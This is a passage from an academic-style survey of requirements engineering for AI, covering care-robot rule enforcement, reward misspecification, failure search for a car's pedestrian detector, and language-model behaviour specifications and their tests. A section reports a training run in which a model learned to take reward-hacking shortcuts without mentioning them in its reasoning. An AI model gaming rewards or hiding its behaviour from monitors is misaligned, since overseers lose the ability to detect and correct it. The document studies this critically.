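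Software can also enforce the rules while the robot is running. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercise and meals. They added software that monitors the conditions in the rules and sends the robot the required action. In 750 tests, the software selected the correct action every time, taking an average of 76 milliseconds. But the researchers entered the conditions directly instead of using the robot's perception, so the tests show that the software applies the rules correctly when its inputs are correct. They do not show whether a robot can detect those conditions itself, which is a particular concern when it has learned to recognise them from data. If the robot mistakes a fallen user for a rug, the event PersonOnFloor never occurs,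 and the robot can leave the user lying there without breaking R3.

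## Systems whose behaviour is learned from data

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written instructions. To build one that tells people from rugs, a robot's developers collect pictures, label them, and run a training program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match the labels well enough. If the robot then mistakes a fallen user for a rug, it has usually not departed from any instruction, because nobody wrote instructions for telling the two apart. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes such a model as a "learned specification derived from data" and notes that the system may behave incorrectly even when its code is correct.

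Engineers could read the specification S in the relation D, S ⊨ R before they built the machine. But no one has written down what a learned component will do with each possible input, and the decisions engineers do make about it are spread over several places. Suppose the care home buys cameras that detect falls and call staff.

| What engineers decide | A requirement they might write |
|---|---|
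| Training data | The recordings include at least 500 falls from wheelchairs |
| Objective | In training, a missed fall counts 20 times as much as a false alarm |
| Threshold | The system calls staff when it is at least 40% confident of a fall |
| Data in use | Bedrooms have enough light at night for the camera to show a person's outline |
| Measured behaviour | The system detects 95% of falls in recordings kept out of training |

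*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026; SDLC means software development life cycle) treats data requirements, such as those on sources, access rights, freshness and retention, as obligations that engineers can test. The paper cites an interview study by Vogelsang and Borg, who found that analysts now have to judge what performance is achievable before anyone commits to it.

Choosing some of these settings also means choosing between conflicting values. Suppose that at a threshold of 80% the cameras catch six of ten falls in a month and send staff into bedrooms needlessly five times, while at 40% they catch nine falls but cause 60 needless visits. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between safety and privacy, perhaps without knowing that residents and night staff disagree about that choice.

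*Reshaping the SDLC* also describes "evaluation-led development", in which a team writes its requirements as a set of reference examples, scoring rules and thresholds, and runs these as tests throughout the system's life. This keeps requirements and tests consistent, but leaves no independent description to check the tests against. If nobody included a wheelchair fall among the examples, the system can pass every test and still miss such falls.

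Engineers can get some of the information they need from documents that machine-learning teams already produce, such as model cards and data sheets, which describe a model or dataset and its limits. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) rewrote information from these documents in three established requirements formats and concluded that the conversion is workable. But the documents record what a model's developers knew about it, so requirements taken from them may cover little of what residents want.

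### Rewards as specifications

In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and training strengthens behaviour that scores highly. The reward function is a specification of the aim, and the training process finds the behaviour. A reward is misspecified when behaviour that scores highly is not what the developers intended.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) defines reward hacking by comparing two reward functions. The true reward correctly implements the intention, while the misspecified reward gives a higher score to some behaviour that departs from it. An output counts as reward hacking if the misspecified reward scores it higher than the true reward does. For example, if the intention is a program that passes all its test cases, the true reward checks every case, while a misspecified one might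 check only the first few.

Reward hacking can come from the scoring rule or from the setting in which the system learns, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), although the boundary is fuzzy. For example, a care robot might earn a point whenever a resident's call light goes out. If it learned to switch off the lights without helping anyone, the developers would have to change what earns the point. If it learned that its training simulator turns off the light whenever the robot bumps into a wall, they would have to repair the simulator. In requirements terms, the first fault is a specification too weak to secure R, and the second is a false assumption about the surroundings.

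Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, derive rewards from people's objectives in a way that recalls the upward steps of van de Poel's values hierarchy. For each objective in a task, the designer asks why it matters until more fundamental ones appear. Drivers want to avoid tolls to save money, for instance, and to avoid traffic to save time. The designer then picks measurable stand-ins for the fundamental objectives, removes redundant ones, and adds up the rest with weights:

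reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a measurement, such as the length of a trip in seconds, and each w is its weight. To find the weights, the designer repeatedly asks someone to choose between two invented trips. If the person accepts ten more minutes to save $3, that rules out every set of weights that values ten minutes at more than $3. The answer to the next question rules out roughly half of the sets that remain.

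The questions are efficient, but no answer can contradict an earlier one, because each question divides only the weights that are still possible. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that someone who answered at random would get a definite reward function and no warning. The stand-ins also need care. Shi and Knox's example of a stand-in for collisions is peak acceleration or jerk, so an emergency stop that saves a child would count against the car. They recommend using several stand-ins for an objective that a system might game, chosen so that satisfying them all requires behaviour close to what was intended.

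Developers can also have a program infer the reward from people's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that this can cause severe misalignment if people favour some situations only because of what they lead to. Staff might prefer recordings in which the robot waits outside a bedroom, because waiting usually leads to the resident's permission. A program that treated waiting as good in itself could keep the robot at the door all day.

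Developers can test a finished reward function by comparing its ranking of behaviours with a stakeholder's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) provides a measure of how closely the two rankings agree, but warns that it may mislead designers if the stakeholder's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### The expectations behind a reward

Definitions of misspecification that compare the specified reward with a true reward assume that a true reward exists. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) reject this assumption and define misspecification in terms of what the user expected to happen.

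Suppose the care home's manager wants a robot to carry clean sheets to the linen store. She rewards it for arriving and deducts a little for every metre it travels. As far as she knows, the only route is the main corridor. But one resident's bedroom has a second door, and the shortest route runs through that room. She sets no penalty for entering the bedroom because she does not think the robot could go through it.

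Mechergui and Sreedharan write an expectation as ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩, where Sₑ is a set of states, O is a comparison such as "=" or ">", and k is a number from 0 to 1. The expectation sets how often the robot may or must be in those states, with later visits counting for less. The manager has two expectations: ⟨{bedroom}, =, 0⟩, which forbids entering the bedroom, and ⟨{store}, >, 0⟩, which requires some chance of reaching the store. Her reward is "human-sufficient" because every plan she thinks the robot might choose would meet both. It is misspecified because, in the real building, at least one plan that is optimal under her reward violates an expectation.

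They also prove that sometimes no reward is right both under the supervisor's beliefs about the situation and in reality. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. If the supervisor has mixed up the switches, any reward she would approve makes the agent press the wrong one. The proof depends on rewards attaching to actions. The agent can take no action after it presses a switch, so the supervisor can reward only the pressing. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, one reward would be right in both cases. This is the familiar advantage of stating a requirement about the world instead of about what the machine does.

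The user's expectations are not written anywhere, so Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm infers possible expectations from the reward and a required model of what the user believes about the surroundings. Using that model, it lists every state that no optimal plan would visit, which the user may want the robot to avoid, and every state that all optimal plans would visit, which the user may want it to visit. For the manager, the first list includes the bedroom and the garden, and the second includes the corridor.

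The algorithm then looks for a plan in the real building that satisfies both lists. The corridor route does, so the robot takes it without asking questions. If building work closes the corridor, no plan satisfies both lists, and the robot asks about the states that are preventing one: "Do I need to visit the corridor?" or "Do I need to avoid the garden?" Each answer either turns an item into a firm rule or removes it from its list. The process ends when the robot has a plan, no plan is possible, or the robot runs out of questions.

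Mechergui and Sreedharan tried this on five kinds of simulated grid with up to 144 squares. Their method needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. For comparison, they ran a simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers a single true reward from the stated one. Its plans violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while the new method is guaranteed to violate none. The comparison is uneven because inverse reward design cannot ask questions. The guarantee assumes correct answers and an accurate model of the user's beliefs. In the experiments, the answers were looked up in the correct solution rather than given by a person.

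A follow-up, *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), relaxes the assumption that the user's beliefs are known. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and doesn't mention either because both seem unavoidable. A planner that sends the tourist by metro meets the request, but the tourist misses the river and the centre. Tulli and colleagues start from a set of possible user beliefs and choose questions so that the user has to answer fewer of them. On grids of 64 squares, they needed about 3.2 questions in most environments, compared with 11.6 for a method that asked about every candidate. They have not yet tested the method with people.

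Both methods recover only the expectations of whoever set the task. If the manager says that the robot may cut through the bedroom, a plan that takes it past the resident's bed with a trolley of sheets meets every expectation in the model, even if the resident objects.

### A penalty on the wrong thing

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the written reasoning for shortcuts (reward hacks).

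Cheng (2026), in a series of forum posts titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

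If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. This estimate is rough because the features are an indirect sign of hacking. But anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

The requirement was that the model should not take shortcuts, but the penalty applied to writing about them. Avoiding shortcuts and not writing about them are nearly equivalent only while the model's written reasoning reflects what it does. Training on the penalty weakened that link, which made the domain assumption behind the penalty less true. Spizzirri predicted a similar problem for transparency, in which a system learns to give convincing explanations that do not match its internal processing.

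There is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also reports, more generally, that training on misspecified rewards makes written reasoning less useful to monitors.

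Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same precaution makes sense for other measures. For example, residents' answers about whether anyone has come in against their wishes stay informative as long as nobody trains the door system, or pays the staff, to improve those answers.

### Searching for failures

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) accept that a learned component will sometimes fail, and use those failures to correct the requirements as well as the software. They demonstrate their framework, REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"), on a simulated car in which a trained model detects pedestrians in camera images and an ordinary program applies the brakes.

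The first step is to search for situations in which D, S ⊨ R does not hold. Engineers write a grammar that builds a scenario from an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child in fog crossing from the left. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios, runs them in a driving simulator, and keeps varying the ones that lead to collisions, late braking or needless braking. The search covers only what the grammar can express, so a grammar that doesn't include dogs will never produce a scenario in which a dog runs into the road.

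The engineers then separate valid failures from spurious ones. A failure is valid if the car breaks a requirement in conditions it is supposed to handle, and spurious if the scenario lies outside those conditions, as extreme fog does. Bennaceur and colleagues counted failures in 50% fog as valid because a car might plausibly meet it. Like van de Poel's "appropriate circumstances", this boundary could excuse almost any failure unless stakeholders agree on it before they see which scenarios the car fails.

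Next, the engineers group the valid failures and add them to a goal model as obstacles, which are conditions that prevent a goal from being met. In the car's model, the goal of safe crossing depends on detecting the pedestrian, on braking, and on the assumption that the pedestrian is visible. Fog is an obstacle because it undermines that assumption. A child's small size in the image is a different obstacle and may need a different repair, because the detector misses the child even though the child is in plain view.

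Engineers can make a repair by changing the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements. The first three change S but not R. Changing the requirements means revising R or stating more exactly the conditions D in which it applies. This can make the formula hold again without making any pedestrian safer, so Bennaceur and colleagues leave the decision to revise R or D to people, who judge which failures are acceptable.

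### The braking experiment

The detector was a small version of the widely used YOLOv5 model, trained on a general collection of images. In 25 baseline runs with varied pedestrians, clothing and locations, it detected both adults and children unreliably. Bennaceur and colleagues then changed a few factors at a time. They ran each combination of distance, crossing direction and pedestrian type 15 times, tested adults and children in varied clothing 15 times each, and did five runs per pedestrian type in 50% fog. The car consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to brake, but failed only occasionally with adults, for example by braking late for someone in bright clothes. The researchers then compared repairs.

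| Repair | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | A bigger version of YOLOv5 | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55; time per image up from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds; the car still braked late at short distances |
| More data | Further training on 1,000 labelled images of children | Collisions in scenarios that had always failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
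| A little data | Brief retraining on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%; failures with children and in fog continued |
| Cautious braking | The car starts to brake at 30% confidence and brakes fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 in 25 runs |
| Requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, response time and confidence | Clearer guarantees |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed, such as how many images the car needed before it reacted.

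They conclude that alignment in this example requires coordinated repairs at several layers, not just more data. Their figures do not quite support that, because the 1,000 images alone eliminated the collisions in normal weather and restored braking in fog. However, the new images came from the same simulator as the tests, and they might help less on a real street. Cautious braking needs no retraining, which is an advantage. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 26%, and they give no figure for how often the cautious car braked unnecessarily. That matters because smooth driving was one of the goals in the model, and an earlier change of thresholds had caused more unnecessary braking.

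Bennaceur and colleagues caution that the results do not separate the effect of REAL from the effect of the repair techniques, which engineers could have used without REAL. They did not compare REAL with another requirements process, and no stakeholders or practitioners took part. The experiment shows that engineers can trace a failure through an obstacle to a repair, and that some repairs work much better than others. It is still unknown whether engineers who use REAL choose better repairs.

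### From collisions to dignity

A collision is easy to recognise because the simulator registers it and nearly everyone agrees that it is bad. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they currently treat failure as binary, so a system either meets a requirement or violates it. There is no such test for a value like dignity, and they leave fairness, privacy and softer requirements to later work.

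Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective has some set of measurable stand-ins. Where none exists, they advise splitting the objective into more concrete ones or redefining it. For a care robot, dignity might become knocking, using the name a resident prefers, and not discussing incontinence in front of visitors. These are worth checking, but a robot could do all of them and still treat a resident as an object. If developers combine them with time saved in a weighted sum, a large enough time saving will outweigh any indignity, so the worst violations have to be hard constraints, as in a goal model.

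The search for failures is the hardest part of REAL to carry over. An evolutionary algorithm may need scores for thousands of scenarios, and residents cannot watch that many simulated conversations. Developers could train another model to score them, but that model would have its own misspecified objective. A search for low scores would then find the scoring model's mistakes as well as the robot's.

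A separate difficulty is that unfairness often cannot be seen in a single run. In the fall-prediction example, the unfairness to men was in the proportion of flags that were wrong, not in any individual flag, so engineers would need to examine many cases together to identify a failure.

The later steps carry over better. Residents could watch a few dozen scripted scenes and say which they would not accept and why. Engineers could group the objections into obstacles, such as "a visitor can hear" or "the robot starts before the resident has answered", and look for repairs at each layer. They might add examples to the training data, or have the robot wait until the visitor leaves. This would find fewer failures than an automatic search, but the residents, whose dignity is at stake, would decide what counts as a failure.

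A car that is unsure whether there is a child ahead can slow down, which is nearly always the safer mistake, but a robot has no equally simple option when it is unsure whether a resident is alone. If it stays silent to avoid embarrassing the resident, they may sit in wet clothes until the next round. Engineers need to ask residents which mistake they would rather live with before setting a threshold for speaking, and different residents may well need different thresholds.

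## Language models and the values they are told to follow

A general-purpose language model may help one person draft a eulogy and another debug a payroll program. The companies that train these models therefore write down in general terms how the models should act, and some publish the result as a behaviour specification. Two examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

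Both work as requirements documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", which is close to what Jackson and Zave mean by a specification. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, so that someone who dislikes an answer can check whether it was a fault or intended.

### Whose values the documents state

Employees of the AI companies write most of the text, as LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in a commentary on government interest in these documents. At OpenAI, anyone in the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed passages, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company also collects public comments and has made many changes in response, but it decides which suggestions to adopt. In March 2026, one of the three goals in the preamble to OpenAI's Model Spec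 was to maintain the company's "license to operate". The company is a stakeholder in its own model, and because it states this interest openly, readers can at least take it into account.

The backgrounds of the people who write a model's constitution may matter as much as their interests. Pourdavood warns in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that a model trained on a constitution may take on the cultural perspective of the particular groups who wrote it.

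The values in the Model Spec have also changed. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) put helpfulness and users' freedom first and described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what the company means by each.

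| Value | What it asks of the model |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety boundaries and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
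| Care | Attend to the circumstances of those affected, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work |

The change may be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two texts and concludes that they are similar in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. It distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating good values and judgement in it. Anthropic wants Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to act well in all circumstances. In requirements engineering terms, the document consists largely of softgoals. It can apply to cases that nobody foresaw, but a tester will find violations harder to establish than with clear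 rules.

OpenAI revised its Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. Spizzirri's objection to fixed encodings of value therefore applies more to any one version of the Spec than to the Spec as a whole, though each model still learns from particular versions.

### Ranking instructions instead of values

OpenAI resolves many conflicts with a "chain of command" that gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. Since September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels from highest to lowest have been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the root and system rules, which mostly forbid actions such as helping to build a bomb. A developer is a business that builds a product on the model, and its instructions outrank those of the product's users.

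The lower levels contain defaults. A user can change a guideline, such as the one on tone, simply by writing in a different style. Truthfulness is a user-level default, so the user has to explicitly ask the model to depart from it. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, it will generally do so, because the request outranks the default against abuse.

This arrangement mostly ranks the people who give instructions, and it can settle a dispute between a developer and a user without anyone deciding whether privacy matters more than safety. But it has no level for people affected by a conversation they take no part in. Suppose the care home buys an assistant that residents can talk to at night, and the manager asks it to summarise what they have said. The company that sells the assistant is the developer and the manager is the user. The residents cannot give instructions in that conversation,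 so their privacy depends on OpenAI's rules about harm and care, and on the law.

### From the document to the model

Developers use a behaviour specification to shape a model's training; the model does not execute it as a computer executes a program. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of using a specification in training. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts using the written principles, and later compares answers by the same principles to produce a training signal. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through the text of a safety specification before it answers. Developers can also break a specification into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains profanity, and turn the results into a reward. This reward can be misspecified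 in the same ways as any other.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour the company intends up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach something contrary to the Spec, and it cannot cover every situation. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version of the Spec, the company acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect it and said it was exploring new training methods. An outsider who sees a model break the Spec may therefore have found either a fault or a requirement that OpenAI has yet to implement.

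For *Side Effects of Character Training*, researchers trained models on different constitutions and scored each model against all of them. Most of the models took on the intended traits. Scoring against every constitution can also show whether training for one set of values shifts a model on others, which testing each model only against its own constitution would miss.

Giving a model the text of the rules when it starts work helps only somewhat. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of AI agents in simulated workplaces, where they often took actions that would break EU law. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44% when the researchers told the agents which jurisdiction applied and gave them the wording of the law, with worked examples of the exact breaches to avoid. The best model reached 70%.

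### Contradictions in the text

A model cannot comply with a specification that contradicts itself. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in the Model Spec of August 2026, which OpenAI has since replaced. They kept the rules in English and used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to check them. They feared that translating the rules into logic, as the SLEEC tools do with robots' rules, would lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must".

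They first divided the Spec into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies and the behaviour it requires. They then sorted the rules into 32 groups by subject and level of authority, since the chain of command already settles conflicts between levels. The model examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied and no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict.

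The model reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers accepted five of them. In one, a developer's program asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and will process the output automatically. One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. OpenAI had revised its guidance on false premises in that August update, so engineers should probably repeat such checks after every change. In another conflict, a local law requires the assistant to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, while the Spec requires it to tell the user.

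At least one of the five conflicts looks doubtful. In it, a parent describes putting a child at risk and asks the assistant to say that they are not a bad parent. According to Xie and colleagues, one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. But they define two rules as conflicting only if no behaviour can satisfy both, and an assistant can satisfy both of these by withholding the reassurance, because reassurance is permitted, not required. They kept the rules in English because of the difference between "may" and "must", but neither the model nor the reviewers seem to have applied this distinction here.

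The comparisons with simpler methods are more convincing. When the researchers gave the model the whole Spec in a single prompt, it reported 16 conflicts, and the reviewers rejected all of them, often because a nearby exception resolved the problem. When the researchers kept the groups of rules but did not require evidence, the model reported 221 conflicts, of which three were valid. The full method cost about $56. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

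Exceptions and worked examples resolve many apparent conflicts if the examples cover hard cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October version is that many of its new examples have answers that several considerations already support. Such examples do little to show what the model should do when its principles conflict.

### Testing models against their specifications

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) started from the modest requirement that a company's model should satisfy the company's own document when judged by the company's own model. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, and kept 20 prompts for each statement. They tested 16 models from six developers. When each company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

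These figures are a poor guide to which company best keeps its promises. Anthropic's document was from 2023, and Google's was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The researchers also chose prompts to produce a spread of good and bad answers, so the percentages do not estimate how often models comply in ordinary use. A model that misinterprets a rule when answering may also make the same mistake when judging answers.

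The most useful result concerns OpenAI's badly written rule on imminent harm, which required the assistant to try to prevent harm in dangerous situations but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if it was wrong. Models that explained how to perform CPR failed the test because the judges applied the rule as written. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the rule was at fault. If developers had used the same judgements as a reward, they would have trained models to withhold first aid instructions.

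OpenAI published its own test in March 2026, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It consists of 596 short conversations, each designed to test one of 225 clauses in the Model Spec. A grader model reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance would mean, then scores the answer from 1 to 7, where 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe interpret these results as real improvement, although they expected some increase just because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

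GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also got the highest score, so some of its lead may come from having graded its own responses. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the conversations are simple and every clause has equal weight. Testing one clause at a time is also unlikely to show how a model behaves when two clauses conflict.

Zhang and colleagues tested this using 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one value. One user, for example, wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After filtering, they gave more than 300,000 distinct scenarios to 12 models from four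 companies.

Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores across models for each value and used the larger as their measure of disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using a vote of three models from different companies to decide whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply in 0.7% of the scenarios where they largely agreed, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. The researchers argue that when very different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In one group of cases, refusing a request breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and granting it breaks a safety rule.

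Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is indirect evidence that a passage is defective. Models can disagree because their training differed, and a real contradiction causes no disagreement if every model resolves it the same way. Disagreement is a good reason to examine a passage, but someone still has to read it to find out whether it is defective.

The judges also disagreed with one another, with any two giving the same verdict in only 68–77% of cases. In the most divisive scenarios, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang for friends on social media, and the model declined. One judge approved because the Spec allows an assistant to push back when a request goes against the user's interests.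 Another considered the refusal a violation because the Spec lets users transform their own material. A better judge might not settle this, since the people who wrote the Spec may never have decided what they wanted in such a case.

### Models as requirements analysts

Software teams also use language models to draft and rank requirements, so a model's value judgements can affect systems that don't include the model. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked models the questions that Jakesch and colleagues had asked AI practitioners and the US public, and also had the models rank requirements.

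The researchers first screened 23 models by repeatedly asking each one to choose the most important values. The 15 most consistent models went on to the main tasks, and the eight most consistent of those also ranked requirements. These eight were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o1-mini, o1-preview, Llama 3.1 405B, WizardLM-2, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. They ran each prompt 50 times and shuffled the options.

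The first three tasks followed the survey. In the first, the eight models chose their five most important values, and as a group they picked the practitioners' top five: fairness, safety, transparency, accountability and privacy. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness. In the second task, the models rated values in the survey's four settings, and in the third they chose between conflicting values.

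Yamani and colleagues conclude that the models generally agreed more with practitioners than with the public. Averaging their published rank correlations over the eight models gives a less uniform picture. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship.)

| Task | Average correlation with the US public | Average correlation with practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the top five values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
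| Rating values in each setting | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Resolving conflicts between two values | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The models were clearly closer to practitioners than to the public only when they chose values in the abstract. In the second task, five of the eight models were closer to practitioners, but on average the models were slightly closer to the public. The comparison group is also in some doubt, because the paper gives the size of the US sample as 516 in one place and 607 in another, and 607 is the number of crowdworkers in the original survey.

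In the fourth task, each model ranked user stories by priority. The stories were for a glucose monitor, a predictor of credit card defaults, a predictor of successful playlists, and a system for placing advertisements. They represented performance, privacy, fairness, autonomy, safety and transparency. The researchers had o1-mini draft the stories from descriptions of real applications, then edited and reviewed them.

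The researchers compared each value's position in this ranking with its position in the second task, making 192 comparisons across the eight models and four settings. The two positions were at most two places apart in 151 comparisons (79%) and identical in 17.7%. Because there are only six positions, a value's places in two unrelated rankings would be at most two apart about 67% of the time and identical about 17% of the time. The importance the models assigned to the values was therefore a very weak guide to how they ranked the requirements.

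The models' ratings of a value and the priority they gave its requirements differed most often for safety. Most models did not rate safety extremely important in marketing or streaming, but they gave the safety requirements for those applications a high priority. In banking, they did the opposite with transparency, rating the value highly but giving its requirements a lower priority. When asked to choose between two values, the models tended to put fairness and privacy above performance, but they ranked the performance requirement first or second in the medical, marketing and streaming applications.

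Yamani and colleagues interpret this as a gap between stated and applied values. The models may instead have been responding to the particular stories, since a safety requirement can be urgent in an application where safety in general seems a minor concern. The researchers did not give the fourth task to people, who might be just as inconsistent. Under either interpretation, a team cannot learn how a model will rank a backlog of requirements by asking it which values matter.

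All eight models date from 2024, and AI companies have since released far more capable ones, so we can probably infer little about current models from the particular rankings. The method is cheap enough for a team to repeat with its own model and requirements before relying on the results.

### The Specification Paradox

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that the more capable AI becomes at producing software, the more the result depends on how well people specify what they want. They build on the computer scientist Fred Brooks's distinction between accidental complexity, which comes from tools, such as the details of a programming language, and essential complexity, which comes from the problem itself, including what different people need. AI can remove much of the accidental complexity, but the essential complexity remains when the coding is done.

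A human programmer who reads "staff can see who visited a resident" may ask whether that includes the cleaners. Sirqueira and Faciroli argue that an AI system may choose an interpretation and build it without asking. If that interpretation is wrong and the same system also writes the tests and documentation, all of them will contain the same mistake and be consistent with one another. Sirqueira and Faciroli call one version of this problem "specification overfitting", in which software satisfies everything in the specification but not the need behind it. The door panel that chimed until residents pressed "Approve" would be an example. They use "specification debt" to mean incomplete and inconsistent requirements that pile up and cause faults each time someone regenerates the software.

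The paradox is an argument based on other people's studies rather than an experiment. In one, GPT-4's accuracy on a task about regulatory requirements rose from about 41% to 81% when it received whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. This shows that models need context, but people may not have to write it as a specification, because a capable agent could read a project's old emails and code, or ask the programmer about the cleaners. Sirqueira and Faciroli's claim that language models do not infer an organisation's unstated aims seems too strong, and the October Model Spec has a section on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend.

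The paradox is convincing when a specification leaves out a choice between competing values, but not when it leaves out a detail covered by accepted practice. If a request doesn't mention how to store passwords, a better model can supply the accepted practice, so the person needs to specify less. But there is no accepted practice for whether relatives may see when a resident is alone. Residents, relatives and staff want different things, and greater intelligence does not give a model the authority to choose between them. OpenAI similarly argues in defense of its Spec that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

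### When the request is silent

Suppose the care home's manager asks a coding agent for an app that lets relatives see who has visited, but does not mention privacy. The agent has to decide whether the app records visit times, how long it keeps them, and whether a resident can switch it off. The values behind these decisions come partly from the model developer's behaviour specification, through its defaults on care and human agency, and partly from whatever else the model learned in training.

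Different models are likely to fill the gap differently. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini emotional depth. Those scenarios were conversations rather than software projects, and the models have since changed. But if the pattern carried over, the manager's choice of supplier would affect the residents' privacy without the manager or the residents knowing that anyone had made a decision about it.

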